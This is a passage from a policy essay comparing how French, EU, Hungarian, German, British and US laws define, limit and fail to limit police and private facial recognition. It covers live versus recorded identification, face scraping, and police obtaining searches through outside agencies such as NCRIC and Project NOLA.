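La Quadrature du Net's 2023 dossier calls legalising the technology one use at a time a dead end. During the trial, users seem to have respected the list. The committee found no use outside the legal limits, and some users held back when unsure. For example, RATP decided not to test crowd detection with its own staff in a closed station. When a marten damaged fibre-optic cables at Versailles, the Paris police did not use the software to find the cause, which people identified by watching the footage.

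But parliament can extend a list as easily as it wrote one. A 2025 report from the Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited to justify making the trial permanent or abandoning it, and gave several reasons to extend it. A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also concluded that it was too early to judge the trial and favoured an extension. The evidence was thin, but if thin evidence is a reason to continue, no one will end a trial without clear proof that it failed, and this one had not measured what the software missed.

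Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security, but the constitutional court struck out the clause in April 2025 because it was unrelated to the original bill. The software then came up again in the lower house's work on the 2030 Winter Games.

The left-wing party La France insoumise proposed the opposite in the Assemblée nationale, with an amendment that would have rewritten Article 10 to ban "algorithmic processing" of images from public cameras and drones everywhere. That wording would remove the argument over biometric data, but read literally it is too broad, because it would also ban software that automatically obscures bystanders. SNCF had to obscure bystanders in 24 video sequences before releasing them to people who had asked for footage of themselves.

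In the summer of 2026, the constitutional court upheld almost all of a new security law known as RIPOST. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance first among the law's main surveillance measures. Parliament had first authorised the technique as a temporary experiment, and was still legislating for it two years after the Olympics.

### BriefCam and the function that stays off

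Article 10 never covered the analysis of recorded footage in criminal investigations, which France regulates separately. French police analyzed such footage with BriefCam, the same program that Boston's police wanted to keep with its face recognition switched off.

On 5 December 2024 the CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six local authorities to correct breaches in their use of BriefCam. According to the Comité d'évaluation's summary of the findings, the police did not generally use the program's face recognition function, but the CNIL had learned of one case in which they used it in a criminal investigation. The ministry also did not treat the program as subject to the rules for investigative software until 2023. It sent the CNIL some of the required compliance documents years after the police began using the tools, and had still not sent others.

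This case shows the weakness of a law that permits software with a face recognition function as long as nobody switches it on, though one case is not evidence of widespread use. The text of Article 10 has the same weakness, because it forbids the software to "use" or "process" certain things but does not mention its capabilities. San Francisco's ban on retaining the technology avoids this problem.

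In December 2023 a judge at the Conseil d'État refused an urgent request to stop a group of municipalities from using video analysis software. The judge found that the case was not urgent enough, partly because the software's face recognition function was not active. An inspector can examine a program to establish that it includes such a function, but needs complete and accurate records to establish that no officer has ever turned it on.

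## When and where a ban applies: live or recorded, in the street or online

France has separate rules for software that watches cameras live and software that searches recordings. The AI Act makes a similar distinction for police use of remote biometric identification. Article 5(1)(h) bans its use in "real time" in public places, with three exceptions, while identification from recordings remains legal under weaker conditions. Article 5(1)(e) separately bans anyone from building face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the web.

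### What the ban on live identification covers

The ban on live identification applies only to use, so a company may sell a live system and a city may install one. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of police who put cameras capable of live face recognition outside places of worship, doctors' offices and bars popular with LGBT+ people. The police may legally install these cameras but not use them to identify everyone who walks past. As with BriefCam in France, an outsider can't tell whether face recognition is switched on.

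Ceiling cameras in a metro station count as "remote", as does an officer's body camera filming a demonstration of hundreds of people, but a biometric ticket gate that passengers knowingly face does not. The guidelines also say that identification can include following someone, for example to see which way a suspect runs. This only partly covers software that tracks an unnamed person from camera to camera, because the guidelines still require a reference database to compare the person with.

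A "publicly accessible space" is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, regardless of who owns it or whether entry is free. Concert halls, shops and buses all qualify. Prisons, border control areas and workplaces with controlled entry do not, so an airport can be only partly publicly accessible. Online spaces are outside the ban because they are not physical. The Commission's example is police identifying someone in a chat room who is suspected of sharing child abuse material, a use few people would object to. But the ban also doesn't apply when police identify everyone at an open online meeting of a political group.

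"Law enforcement" covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting criminal offences, including work that others do on behalf of the police. A supermarket looking for known shoplifters on its own account is outside the ban, though data protection law may prohibit the practice, as the Dutch regulator told one supermarket. The purpose matters for police searches too. In some countries, the police look for vulnerable missing adults under an administrative procedure, with no crime suspected, and the Commission considers such searches to fall under the GDPR instead.

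| Situation | Does the live ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan everyone entering a concert | Yes, unless an exception applies | All the conditions are met |
| Police search the concert footage after an incident | No | Not real-time |
| Police identify a suspect live in a chat room | No | Not a physical space |
| Officers scan faces at a border crossing point | No | Not publicly accessible |
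| An arena looks for people it has banned | No | Not law enforcement |
| Police look for a shoplifter in the street | Yes | Shoplifting is not in the exceptions |

### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
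- locating or identifying someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the country concerned punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Annex II covers a fairly broad range of crimes, although the Future of Privacy Forum calls the exceptions narrow. The 16 entries include murder, rape and terrorism, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other listed crimes. A police force with a long list of drug suspects could find a reason to scan most large crowds.

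A further condition in Article 5(2) prevents this by allowing police to use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". In the Commission's example, police at a city festival may not compare everyone who arrives with a general list of wanted people, even if some on the list are wanted for drug trafficking. They may look for one trafficker if they have a photograph and reason to believe he will be there. They need not know the person's name. If they expect an attack by a terrorist group, they can search for its members using a database of their faces, without knowing which member will carry it out.

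Each use also needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, and limits on its duration, area and targets. In urgent cases, the Act lets police start using the system first and request approval within 24 hours. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights before deploying the system, and notify two regulators after each use.

Police cannot rely on any of the exceptions until their member state passes a law authorising live identification. That law can allow less than the Act does but not more. Where no such law exists, the ban has applied without exception since 2 February 2025, even to searches for a kidnapped child. A government must send its law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, but sending it creates no presumption that the law complies with the Act.

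### What applies to recordings

Recorded or "post" identification involves the same operations as live identification, but on material collected earlier, such as CCTV footage (Verfassungsblog, *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification*, 2024). Article 26(10) of the AI Act treats this as a high-risk use. To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, police must get approval from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

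There is no list of serious crimes, and police need no approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption could cover much of the ordinary work of identifying people from CCTV.

In one example from the Commission's guidelines, the ban applies only if police use facial recognition live. In an imagined member state, failing to give notice of a street protest is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. Police take footage of the protest from street cameras and compare the organiser's face with photographs on social media. The guidelines say that the Act does not prohibit this. Doing the same thing live would be illegal because the offence is far too minor to qualify for an exception.

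According to the guidelines, the rules on searching recordings were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed the Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, including these searches, to December 2027. Until then, police who search recordings must follow national law and the EU's directive on police data, but not Article 26(10).

### How short a delay still counts as live

Article 3(42) of the EU AI Act calls a system real-time if capture, comparison and identification all happen "without a significant delay". Systems with "limited short delays" also count as real-time, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but the article sets no limit in minutes. The European Commission says that delays need to be assessed case by case, but that a delay is certainly significant once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

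Under this test, the same delay can have different results. A traveller passes through a station gate in a few seconds, while a demonstrator may stay in a square for three hours. If police search both people's pictures ten minutes after taking them, the search at the station is probably recorded identification, and the search in the square may well be live. This makes some sense, because police can still walk over to the demonstrator. But the test only settles cases where the person has gone, when the delay counts as significant. It leaves open whether a delay can also be significant while the person is still there.

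A search run ten minutes late can reveal nearly as much as an immediate one. Police can learn a person's name from it, then use the name to find an address where they can wait. Suppose software searched the footage from every station in a city, always ten minutes behind. It could show where someone got on a train, where they got off and which exit they used, even though they would have left each station before the search. Each search on its own might count as recorded. A court could instead treat the whole arrangement as one live system with a short delay, and I think it should, but the guidelines contain no example like this.

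Lawmakers gave two main reasons in Recital 32 for treating live use as worse. Live identification can make many people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining assemblies. It also has immediate effects, with little opportunity to check or correct a result. The second reason does distinguish live from recorded use, because officers who receive an alert in the street have seconds to decide whether to stop someone, while a detective with a recording has time to compare the pictures carefully, look for other evidence and ask a colleague.

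The first reason applies to recordings too. Someone deciding whether to join a march probably cares whether the police will learn their name, and much less whether that happens the same afternoon or a week later. In one respect recordings are the greater threat, because a live system can only find people already on a police list. With a recording, police can decide later whom to look for, or try to identify everyone who came, for as long as they keep the footage.

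### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary tested this distinction within weeks of the ban taking effect. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party and its allies, amended three laws. The amendments banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, in effect banning Budapest Pride, and made attending one an infraction, a minor offence punishable by a fine. They also allowed police to use facial recognition for every kind of infraction, where previously they could use it only for those that carried a custodial sentence.

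The *Legal analysis* by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, describes how the searches work. The Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences keeps face templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, so the database covers much of the population. In the standard procedure, police send the institute a picture and two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions and identity checks, police can use a faster procedure called automatic comparison. They submit a still image directly to the system, the software returns the five closest matches, and the police choose among them without the institute's experts.

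EDRi argues that this amounts to live identification. Police commonly film demonstrations and can open an infraction case on the spot. As EDRi understands the law, they can also be connected to the database during the march. They could therefore identify a marcher from a video still before that person goes home. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), in a submission with two other rights groups, also warned that police could identify participants in "near-real-time".

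According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission took the more cautious position that legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used the software live or afterwards. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that using it at the march would clearly breach the GDPR either way.

Hungary could defend the law under the AI Act on two grounds. First, the software analyses stills taken from existing footage, which looks like identification from recordings. Second, infractions are not crimes in Hungarian law, so finding people who commit them might not be "law enforcement" in the Act's sense.

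The second argument is weak. It would give people suspected of minor offences less protection from live identification than people suspected of murder. EU courts also decide for themselves what counts as a criminal offence, based on the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how national law labels it. EDRi adds that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and that a search for the organisers would capture everyone else's face.

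On timing, Hungary has a better case. EDRi relies partly on what the system could do and on the fact that the law does not rule out live searches. But the Act bans a use rather than a capability, and the Hungarian law also permits a search a week after the march, which the ban does not cover. EDRi acknowledged that it had inferred police practice from the legislation, and filed a freedom of information request to check. Its argument would be very strong against a search made during the march. Against the law as a whole, the better objection is that it authorises live searches for offences outside the exceptions, although Article 5(5) forbids national laws from authorising more than the Act allows.

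None of this would help a marcher whom police identified the following week. The rules on recorded searches did not yet apply, and they will not exclude minor offences when they do. Other EU law may offer more protection. Michael Veale, a specialist in technology law, thought Hungary might invoke the protection of children, but that this was unlikely to be a valid reading of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Rights groups also asked the Commission to take action against Hungary, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

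The dispute over Pride has mostly been settled without resolving the question of facial recognition. In April 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the child protection provision on which the assembly ban depended, and Orbán lost an election. Police accepted the Pride march planned for 27 June. But the 2025 rules were still in force in June, when six organisations asked the new government to repeal them, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). They wanted the facial recognition law restored to its earlier wording, and then a public consultation on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology.

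On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) also covers the vote. The change removes the stated ground for banning Pride. Separate legislation extended facial recognition to every infraction, including jaywalking, and the vote does not by itself undo that.

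### Building face databases from the web

Any identification, live or recorded, needs a set of known faces to search. Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that build or add to face recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of pictures from the internet or CCTV. Scraping means collecting material automatically, usually with a program that goes from page to page. The ban covers companies as well as police, applies to sale as well as use, and has no exception for serious crime.

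The European Commission's main example of the banned practice closely matches Clearview AI's business of selling searches of faces gathered from the web. The ban applies even if people posted the pictures publicly, and a company can't avoid it by scraping one group of people after another until it has everyone's pictures.

The ban does not cover voice recordings or scraping done without AI. It also does not cover a database completed before February 2025, as long as nobody adds to it by the banned method, and an old collection of faces stays useful for years. Data protection law still applies, and the Commission considers that it offers no legal basis for scraping faces in this way or for using the results.

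The guidelines are inconsistent about databases made for other purposes. They say it is enough that a database "can be used for facial recognition", but then exclude databases used only to train or test AI models, where nobody identifies the people pictured. Many training databases could be used for recognition with little extra work. The exclusion therefore depends on how the owner uses the pictures, and the owner can change that use after the scraping is finished.

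### Germany's plan to search the open web

German governments have wanted to let police search publicly available web pages for faces that match a suspect's picture. In October 2024 the Bundestag passed a bill allowing this, but the upper house, the Bundesrat, refused its consent. The interior ministry revived the idea in a draft the following year.

Whether such a search is compatible with Article 5(1)(e) depends on whether police can do it without a database. The Commission's guidelines help the German side. In them, the Commission treats a system that receives one person's picture and searches the internet for matches as "targeted" scraping, and doubts whether the matches would be in a "database".

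Critics reply that nobody can search the web by face without indexing it first. Suppose a program can download and analyse 1,000 pictures a second and keeps nothing. It would need more than 11 days to check a billion pictures, and it would have to start again for the next suspect. If it had stored a template of every face on the first pass, later searches could take seconds. A service that quickly searches a large part of the web must therefore use a stored index, whether the police own the index or pay a company that does.

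But at the same speed, searching 100,000 pictures from the websites of clubs and schools in one town would take under two minutes, and the program could delete each face after comparing it. So the critics are right about searching the whole web, but not about every search police might want to make.

Even the small search is targeted only in the sense that the police want one person. The software has to measure every face it finds to learn which is the suspect's. The Commission's guidelines elsewhere describe targeted scraping as collecting pictures "only of specific individuals", and say that a database can be temporary. A program that held the town's faces for two minutes while it searched them might therefore be using a database.

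The claim that there is no database also causes a problem for the police. According to the same guidelines, biometric identification is impossible without a reference database. A web search without one would therefore not be identification under the Act, and the safeguards for recorded searches would not apply. Yet the guidelines class comparing the protest organiser's face with social media photographs as high-risk identification. I don't see how the Commission can hold both positions. A German law could avoid some of the uncertainty by stating which sites police may search, what they may store and for how long.

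### Britain's three uses

The AI Act does not bind British police, but how they classify their own searches is a useful comparison. The government's December 2025 consultation, held ahead of planned legislation, distinguishes three uses of facial recognition. In live use, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. In retrospective use, police compare a picture from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell with stored images, mainly photographs of people they have arrested. In operator-initiated use, an officer photographs someone with a phone and checks the picture immediately.

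According to the consultation, police run more than 25,000 retrospective searches a month. That figure isn't directly comparable with the number of faces scanned by live cameras, because a retrospective search starts with one picture chosen by an officer, while a live camera checks everyone who passes, nearly all of whom are of no interest to the police. But it does show that retrospective searching is routine police work, and a British copy of Article 5(1)(h) would not restrict it.

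Operator-initiated searches fit the EU's division least well. The person is still there when the result arrives, so the search is live in the ordinary sense. The Commission says that secretly photographing someone and immediately searching for the face may fall under the ban, depending on the circumstances. The search is much less likely to be banned if the officer stops the person and takes the picture openly. Recital 33 of the AI Act preserves the power of police to check the identity of someone who is present, including by searching databases when the person refuses to give a name or cannot prove it. The legality of two searches made on the same street with the same phone, software and database could therefore depend on whether the person knew about the photograph.

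## Who is bound: police forces, outside agencies and private networks

American immigration agents also use phones to photograph people in the street and run facial recognition searches, sometimes in cities that have banned the technology. This does not violate the city bans, because most of them bind only the city's own departments, however fully they define the technology. City police can benefit from the same gap if a neighbouring force, a regional intelligence centre or a private camera network runs the search for them. Whether a detective may request that search or use the result depends on which actions the ban prohibits.

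### What each verb covers

The ban by the City of Somerville (2019), near Boston, makes it unlawful for officials to "obtain, retain, access, or use" a face surveillance system or any information obtained from one. The word "access" covers an officer who logs in to another agency's system, and the information clause covers one who receives a match from someone else's search. But an officer who asks for a search and gets no match has arguably obtained nothing.

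Harrison and Davila (2019), in *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, asked their fellow councillors in Berkeley, California, to add the verb "request" to the rule. An officer would then break the rule by making a request, regardless of the result.

Minneapolis police had used the county sheriff's face recognition system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. A ban on buying software would not have stopped those searches. The city's 2021 ordinance also forbids access to the technology through partner agencies and requests to those agencies. It bars agreements with third parties as well, which the Tenth Amendment Center (2021) expected to stop searches through companies such as Clearview AI. Portland, Oregon, forbids its agencies to direct outsiders to use the technology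 for them, according to a Tenth Amendment Center article on that city.

Unsolicited face recognition results are harder to regulate. The Berkeley proposal required officials to destroy such results and barred their use "for any purpose", but made an exception for unsolicited evidence about a specific crime, the kind police are most likely to receive. Boston's ordinance has a similar exception. Its first draft would have let police use any face recognition evidence about a specific crime, even if they had ordered the search. The Boston City Council added the condition that the evidence "was not generated by or at the request of Boston".

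| What the police do | Words that cover it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep software they no longer use | "retain", "possess" | Somerville, Boston |
| Log in to another agency's system | "access" | Somerville, Boston, Minneapolis |
| Ask another agency to search | "request", or a ban on directing others | Berkeley's proposal, Minneapolis, Portland |
| Hire a company to search | A ban on agreements with third parties | Boston, Minneapolis |
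| Use a result they asked for | "information obtained" or "derived" from the technology | Somerville, Boston, Minneapolis |
| Use a result they did not ask for | The same words, with no exception for unsolicited evidence | Somerville |

### Six bans with openings

For its 2021 article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, The Markup examined 17 bans by reading official documents and interviewing local officials. Officials in six of the places said police could still get information from face searches run by others. The six were Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison in Wisconsin, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

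Cities differ in which outside facial recognition results their police may use, or say they may use. Pittsburgh's ordinance "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that another government body operates, so city police may run searches through a state system. Easthampton's police said they could use results from other police forces but not from businesses, while Madison's said they could use results from businesses. Northampton's police chief said police there could use results from both, but Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that the city's law has "no carve-outs" and forbids police to spend even staff time on facial recognition. The chief may therefore have misread the ban rather than found a gap in its wording.

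The review shows what officials believed they were allowed to do. It did not count searches, and a city's absence from the list of six does not show that its police complied. San Francisco was not on the list, although its officers had already started making requests that later became public.

### Asking the next town

MacMillan (2024), writing in the Washington Post, used police documents, public records requests and confidential sources to show that officers in Austin, Texas, and San Francisco had asked other forces to run searches for them.

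Austin officers emailed police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, at least six times between May 2022 and January 2024 to ask for face searches. Leander police subscribed to Clearview, and one officer there ran most of the searches. "I was referred to you by our Robbery Unit," an Austin detective wrote to him. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without a clear request. Officers appear to have believed that some of the 13 searches found the right person. Two of the men identified were in jail or awaiting trial when the Post published its report, and one of them said he was innocent.

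Austin's ban was worded broadly enough to cover the searches. The city council had forbidden employees to use "information obtained" from facial recognition, except in cases of imminent danger and with the city manager's approval. The police department said that nobody had authorised the searches and promised to review them.

San Francisco's police reported making five requests in 2020 and 2021. Four went to a regional intelligence centre or its equivalent, and at least one went to police in neighbouring Daly City.

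Two officers made the requests to outside agencies, in cases of robbery, assault and stabbing, and none produced a match. The department accepts that the requests broke the ban. It could have argued that they didn't, because the December 2019 amendment limited the ban to technology on city-issued equipment and the outside agencies presumably used their own.

These numbers are minimums, because requests made by phone don't appear in emails, but they are small compared with the 237 searches that Minneapolis police made in the five years before their ban. The cities differ, but the handful of known requests in San Francisco suggests that the ban there stopped more searches than it moved elsewhere.

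### The case for accepting outside help

In 2020 San Francisco police sent out a bulletin asking for help identifying a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), a partnership of federal, state and local agencies that the city's facial recognition ban does not cover, ran his photograph through face-matching software and replied with a name. NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, has defended sharing matches. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," he told The Markup. He later told MacMillan that his analysts would not "just sit on" a lead about a murder suspect.

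This argument is persuasive when police receive a lead they did not ask for. A detective who has read a suspect's name cannot easily forget it, and a rule that requires the detective to ignore it could leave a dangerous person free. Police may also not know how a tip originated. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts, who wants stricter laws, acknowledges that this is difficult to trace.

The argument is weaker for searches that police request, because the city has already weighed the benefit of solving more crimes and decided against the technology. The argument also depends on telling requested searches from unrequested ones. NCRIC runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request, so an officer who sends it a bulletin can expect a face search without mentioning faces. Under Boston's wording, a court would have to decide whether asking for a name counts as asking for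 a face search.

Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told MacMillan that city police commonly used bulletins in this way. A police spokesman called that an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The 2020 case shows that the practice can happen, but not that it was routine. The department said its officers had recognised the man before the match arrived, and it would not use such matches in future.

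### What happened to the officers and the cases

San Francisco imposed no penalty on the department, which would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. The public learned of the five requests because the ordinance requires an annual report on surveillance technology. Austin offers no similar example of disclosure through required reporting, and information there came out through records requests and leaks.

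Defendants often cannot find out either. Police usually treat a match as a lead rather than evidence, and prosecutors in most places do not have to disclose it. Somerville and Boston both exclude evidence obtained in breach of their bans, but only from proceedings under the city's jurisdiction. Somerville's text mentions courts and grand juries, though a city has little power over what a state criminal court admits.

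Some cities let residents sue. In Boston, anyone can seek a court order, and the city must pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees. In San Francisco, a breach becomes grounds for a lawsuit if the department does not correct it within 30 days of receiving notice, according to the text quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*. A department can correct a missing policy by writing one, but it is less clear how it could correct a search that is already over.

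In 2024, Secure Justice, a group whose director helped draft San Francisco's ordinance, sued over police use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that police had by then admitted six breaches of the ban and that the group believed there were more. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a court threw out an earlier lawsuit over police use of a business district's cameras during the 2020 protests, and the plaintiffs lost their appeal. EFF, the digital rights group that brought that case with the ACLU, still considers the right to sue essential because officials rarely have the resources to oversee other officials well.

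San Francisco acted faster when its own data went to outside agencies. In May 2026 its police found that NCRIC had searched their licence-plate records 299 times in about a year for federal or out-of-state agencies, and they ended the centre's access (Zhou, 2026, *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries*). Mission Local (2026) describes this as at least the second such breach. Other agencies can avoid the rules on the city's data by going through the same kind of partner that city police can use to avoid their own rules.

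### Project NOLA

Project NOLA, a private nonprofit in New Orleans run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, went further than answering requests. It has about 5,000 cameras, many of them on homes and businesses, and more than 200 can recognise faces. The software compares passers-by with a "hot list" of roughly 250 people, including some whom the nonprofit itself considers violent criminals, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Who Controls Live Facial Recognition?*. From 2023, officers who had installed its app received an alert with a location when a camera found a possible match. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests.

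A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to investigate certain violent crimes, and required trained examiners at a state facility to check the results. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* points out that these rules assume the police do the searching. Project NOLA had no contract with the department and completed its search before an officer received a phone alert, so the examiners did not check the results.

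Accounts differ on whether this was a gap in the law or a breach of it. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, calls it a clear violation. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, who paused the alerts in April 2025, said more cautiously in an interview summarised by ALT 92.3 that "we weren't sure it fully squared with the city's ordinance". The critics' reading is better, because an officer who installs an app to receive face matches is using facial recognition in any ordinary sense.

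The department has since taken a narrower view of the word "use". *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) draws on emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher, obtained through records requests. They show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could find suspects. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that its requests to Lagarde were not a "use" of facial recognition. San Francisco's police had conceded that their own requests were. Including the verb "request" in the laws would have settled the matter in both cities.

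The emails do not show that live alerts resumed, although the title of Stanley's article suggests they did. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported in December 2025 that officers could again watch the cameras remotely but the alerts remained off. Searching recordings for a face is different from sending live alerts, but it can reveal more about a person's past. One officer wanted footage of a suspect wearing a particular bag before a robbery.

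Kirkpatrick asked the council to allow live alerts again, saying that police had "seen the benefit", and supporters credit the network with helping to reduce crime. Crime may have fallen for other reasons, and no controlled comparison tested the alerts. A proposed ordinance would have let the police or an outside operator run live recognition but banned using the data for immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. The council postponed the vote and, by Stanley's account, later declined to pass the ordinance.

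Private control also weakens oversight. Public records laws largely do not cover Project NOLA, so Wollenweber had to rely on the police side of the correspondence. He told Stanley that nobody audits the hot list, and that staff had added associates of an arrested person after finding them on social media.

### Federal agents with phones

City bans do not bind federal agencies, because the US Constitution prevents cities from regulating federal operations. Early in 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent thousands of immigration agents to the Minneapolis area. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes their use of Mobile Fortify, an app that photographs a face and searches for it in several government databases. Minneapolis has one of the strictest bans, but it did not apply to these agents, although it would have prohibited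 a city police officer from borrowing an agent's phone to do the same.

Illinois and Chicago sued over the app in January 2026. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* reports that their complaint cites more than 100,000 uses in the field. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had previously used facial recognition only at ports of entry and in investigations of child sexual exploitation. DHS defends the app by citing "formal privacy oversight" and strict limits on the data. But an internal document obtained by 404 Media states that people cannot refuse a scan and that the department keeps the pictures for 15 years, whether or not the person is a citizen.

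DHS also wants local police to scan faces for it. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) released an app for them in November 2025. ICE has since planned a second app, called Task Force Module, for potentially more than 1,000 local agencies, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting. The app would search more than 250 million records and display an instruction either not to detain the person under ICE's authority or to contact ICE with a reference code.

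City bans would affect these officers differently. Boston's ban forbids an official to "access" or "use" such a system, whoever owns it. Pittsburgh's exception for technology run by another government body would probably allow the app. In San Francisco, because of the limit to city-issued products, the answer could depend on who issued the officer's phone.

### Two bills in Congress

Democrats in Congress, then in the minority in both houses, introduced two bills in early 2026 that define what they regulate in opposite ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* (2026) names products. It would require DHS to stop using Mobile Fortify, Mobile Identify (an app for local police) "or successor applications", except to identify people at ports of entry. It would also bar DHS from sharing the apps with other agencies and require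 it to disable copies on non-DHS phones.

The bill clearly covers Mobile Fortify, but DHS could argue that an app with another purpose or supplier is not a "successor". The bill also would not affect ICE's separate contract with Clearview, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates to September 2025. Its rules on destroying pictures protect only US citizens.

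The *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines the technology it restricts very broadly. The definition covers software that identifies people by face, voice, gait or another unchangeable trait read from a distance, and software that logs the face, head or body to infer emotion, associations, activities or location. Covered officers include ICE and CBP staff and contractors who enforce immigration law, and local police authorised to do so under a 287(g) agreement. They could not "acquire, possess, access, or use" the technology, or use information from a system that someone else operates. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue.

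This would close the route through local police and private suppliers, but it would not cover an agent from another federal body who helped with an immigration raid, unless that agent was working for ICE or CBP. The bill also exempts fingerprints "not ascertained from a distance". According to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*, Mobile Fortify can photograph fingerprints with a phone camera. DHS might argue that the exemption covers these photographs because the camera is only a few centimetres from the finger.

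In other respects, the bill may cover too much. It has no exception for ports of entry, where CBP checks travellers' faces, or for phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face. An agent with an ordinary iPhone might "possess" a banned system, a problem San Francisco had to fix in 2019.

### Laws that bind only companies

BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, has the opposite gap. It binds any "private entity", a term that excludes state and local government agencies. It also exempts contractors while they work for those agencies, and financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That law regulates how financial institutions handle customers' information but does not require consent to a face scan.

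The exemption for financial institutions covers more than banks. In *Duerr v. Bradley University* (2022), a federal judge dismissed a claim about software that monitored students during online exams, because the university's role in student lending made it a financial institution under the federal law.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), the same face-matching software needs written consent in a clothes shop but not in a bank or a police station. An Illinois police force would owe nothing under the Act, however many faces it searched. Google and YouTube agreed to pay just over $6 million to settle BIPA claims about two video-editing features, and a judge approved the settlement in February 2026, according to Mealey's *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action* (2026).

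Legislators can have good reasons to treat police separately, since asking a suspect for written consent would defeat most investigations. But an exemption only makes sense if another law sets conditions for police, and BIPA sets none. Britain may create the reverse imbalance, because the Home Office has confined its planned reforms to law enforcement. Page criticises this in *Two cameras, two rules*, and wants live facial recognition in public places to follow consistent standards whoever operates it.

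### Portland's ban on private use

In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, passed two ordinances on facial recognition, one for city agencies and one for private entities. The Markup called them the most comprehensive ban to that date. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, which it had never lobbied before. Local business groups sought exceptions for banks, hotels, shops and others, and the state's bankers wanted to be able to give police facial recognition evidence after robberies.

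The City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* bans private use of the technology in "places of public accommodation", such as shops and restaurants. It makes exceptions for meeting legal obligations, unlocking one's own or an employer's device, and detecting faces in social media. Anyone injured by a material violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater.

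| Who runs the search | San Francisco's ban | BIPA | Portland's two ordinances |
|---|---|---|---|
| City police | Bound | Exempt | Bound |
| County or state police | Not bound | Exempt | Not bound |
| Federal agents | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| A shop | Not bound | Bound | Bound |
| A bank branch | Not bound | Usually exempt | Bound, unless a law requires the search |

The Tenth Amendment Center, which supports limits on government surveillance, objects that the ban on private use interferes with property rights. It would rather forbid companies from sharing face data with government. That would cut off police access to the data, but a shop could still turn away a customer whom its software had mistaken for a thief.

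Portland's definition is also narrower than it looks. It includes "verifying" and "detecting" faces, but only by processes that use "Face Recognition", which the city defines as a one-to-many search. The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover a shop that checks a customer's face against a single stored picture, or one that only estimates customers' ages.

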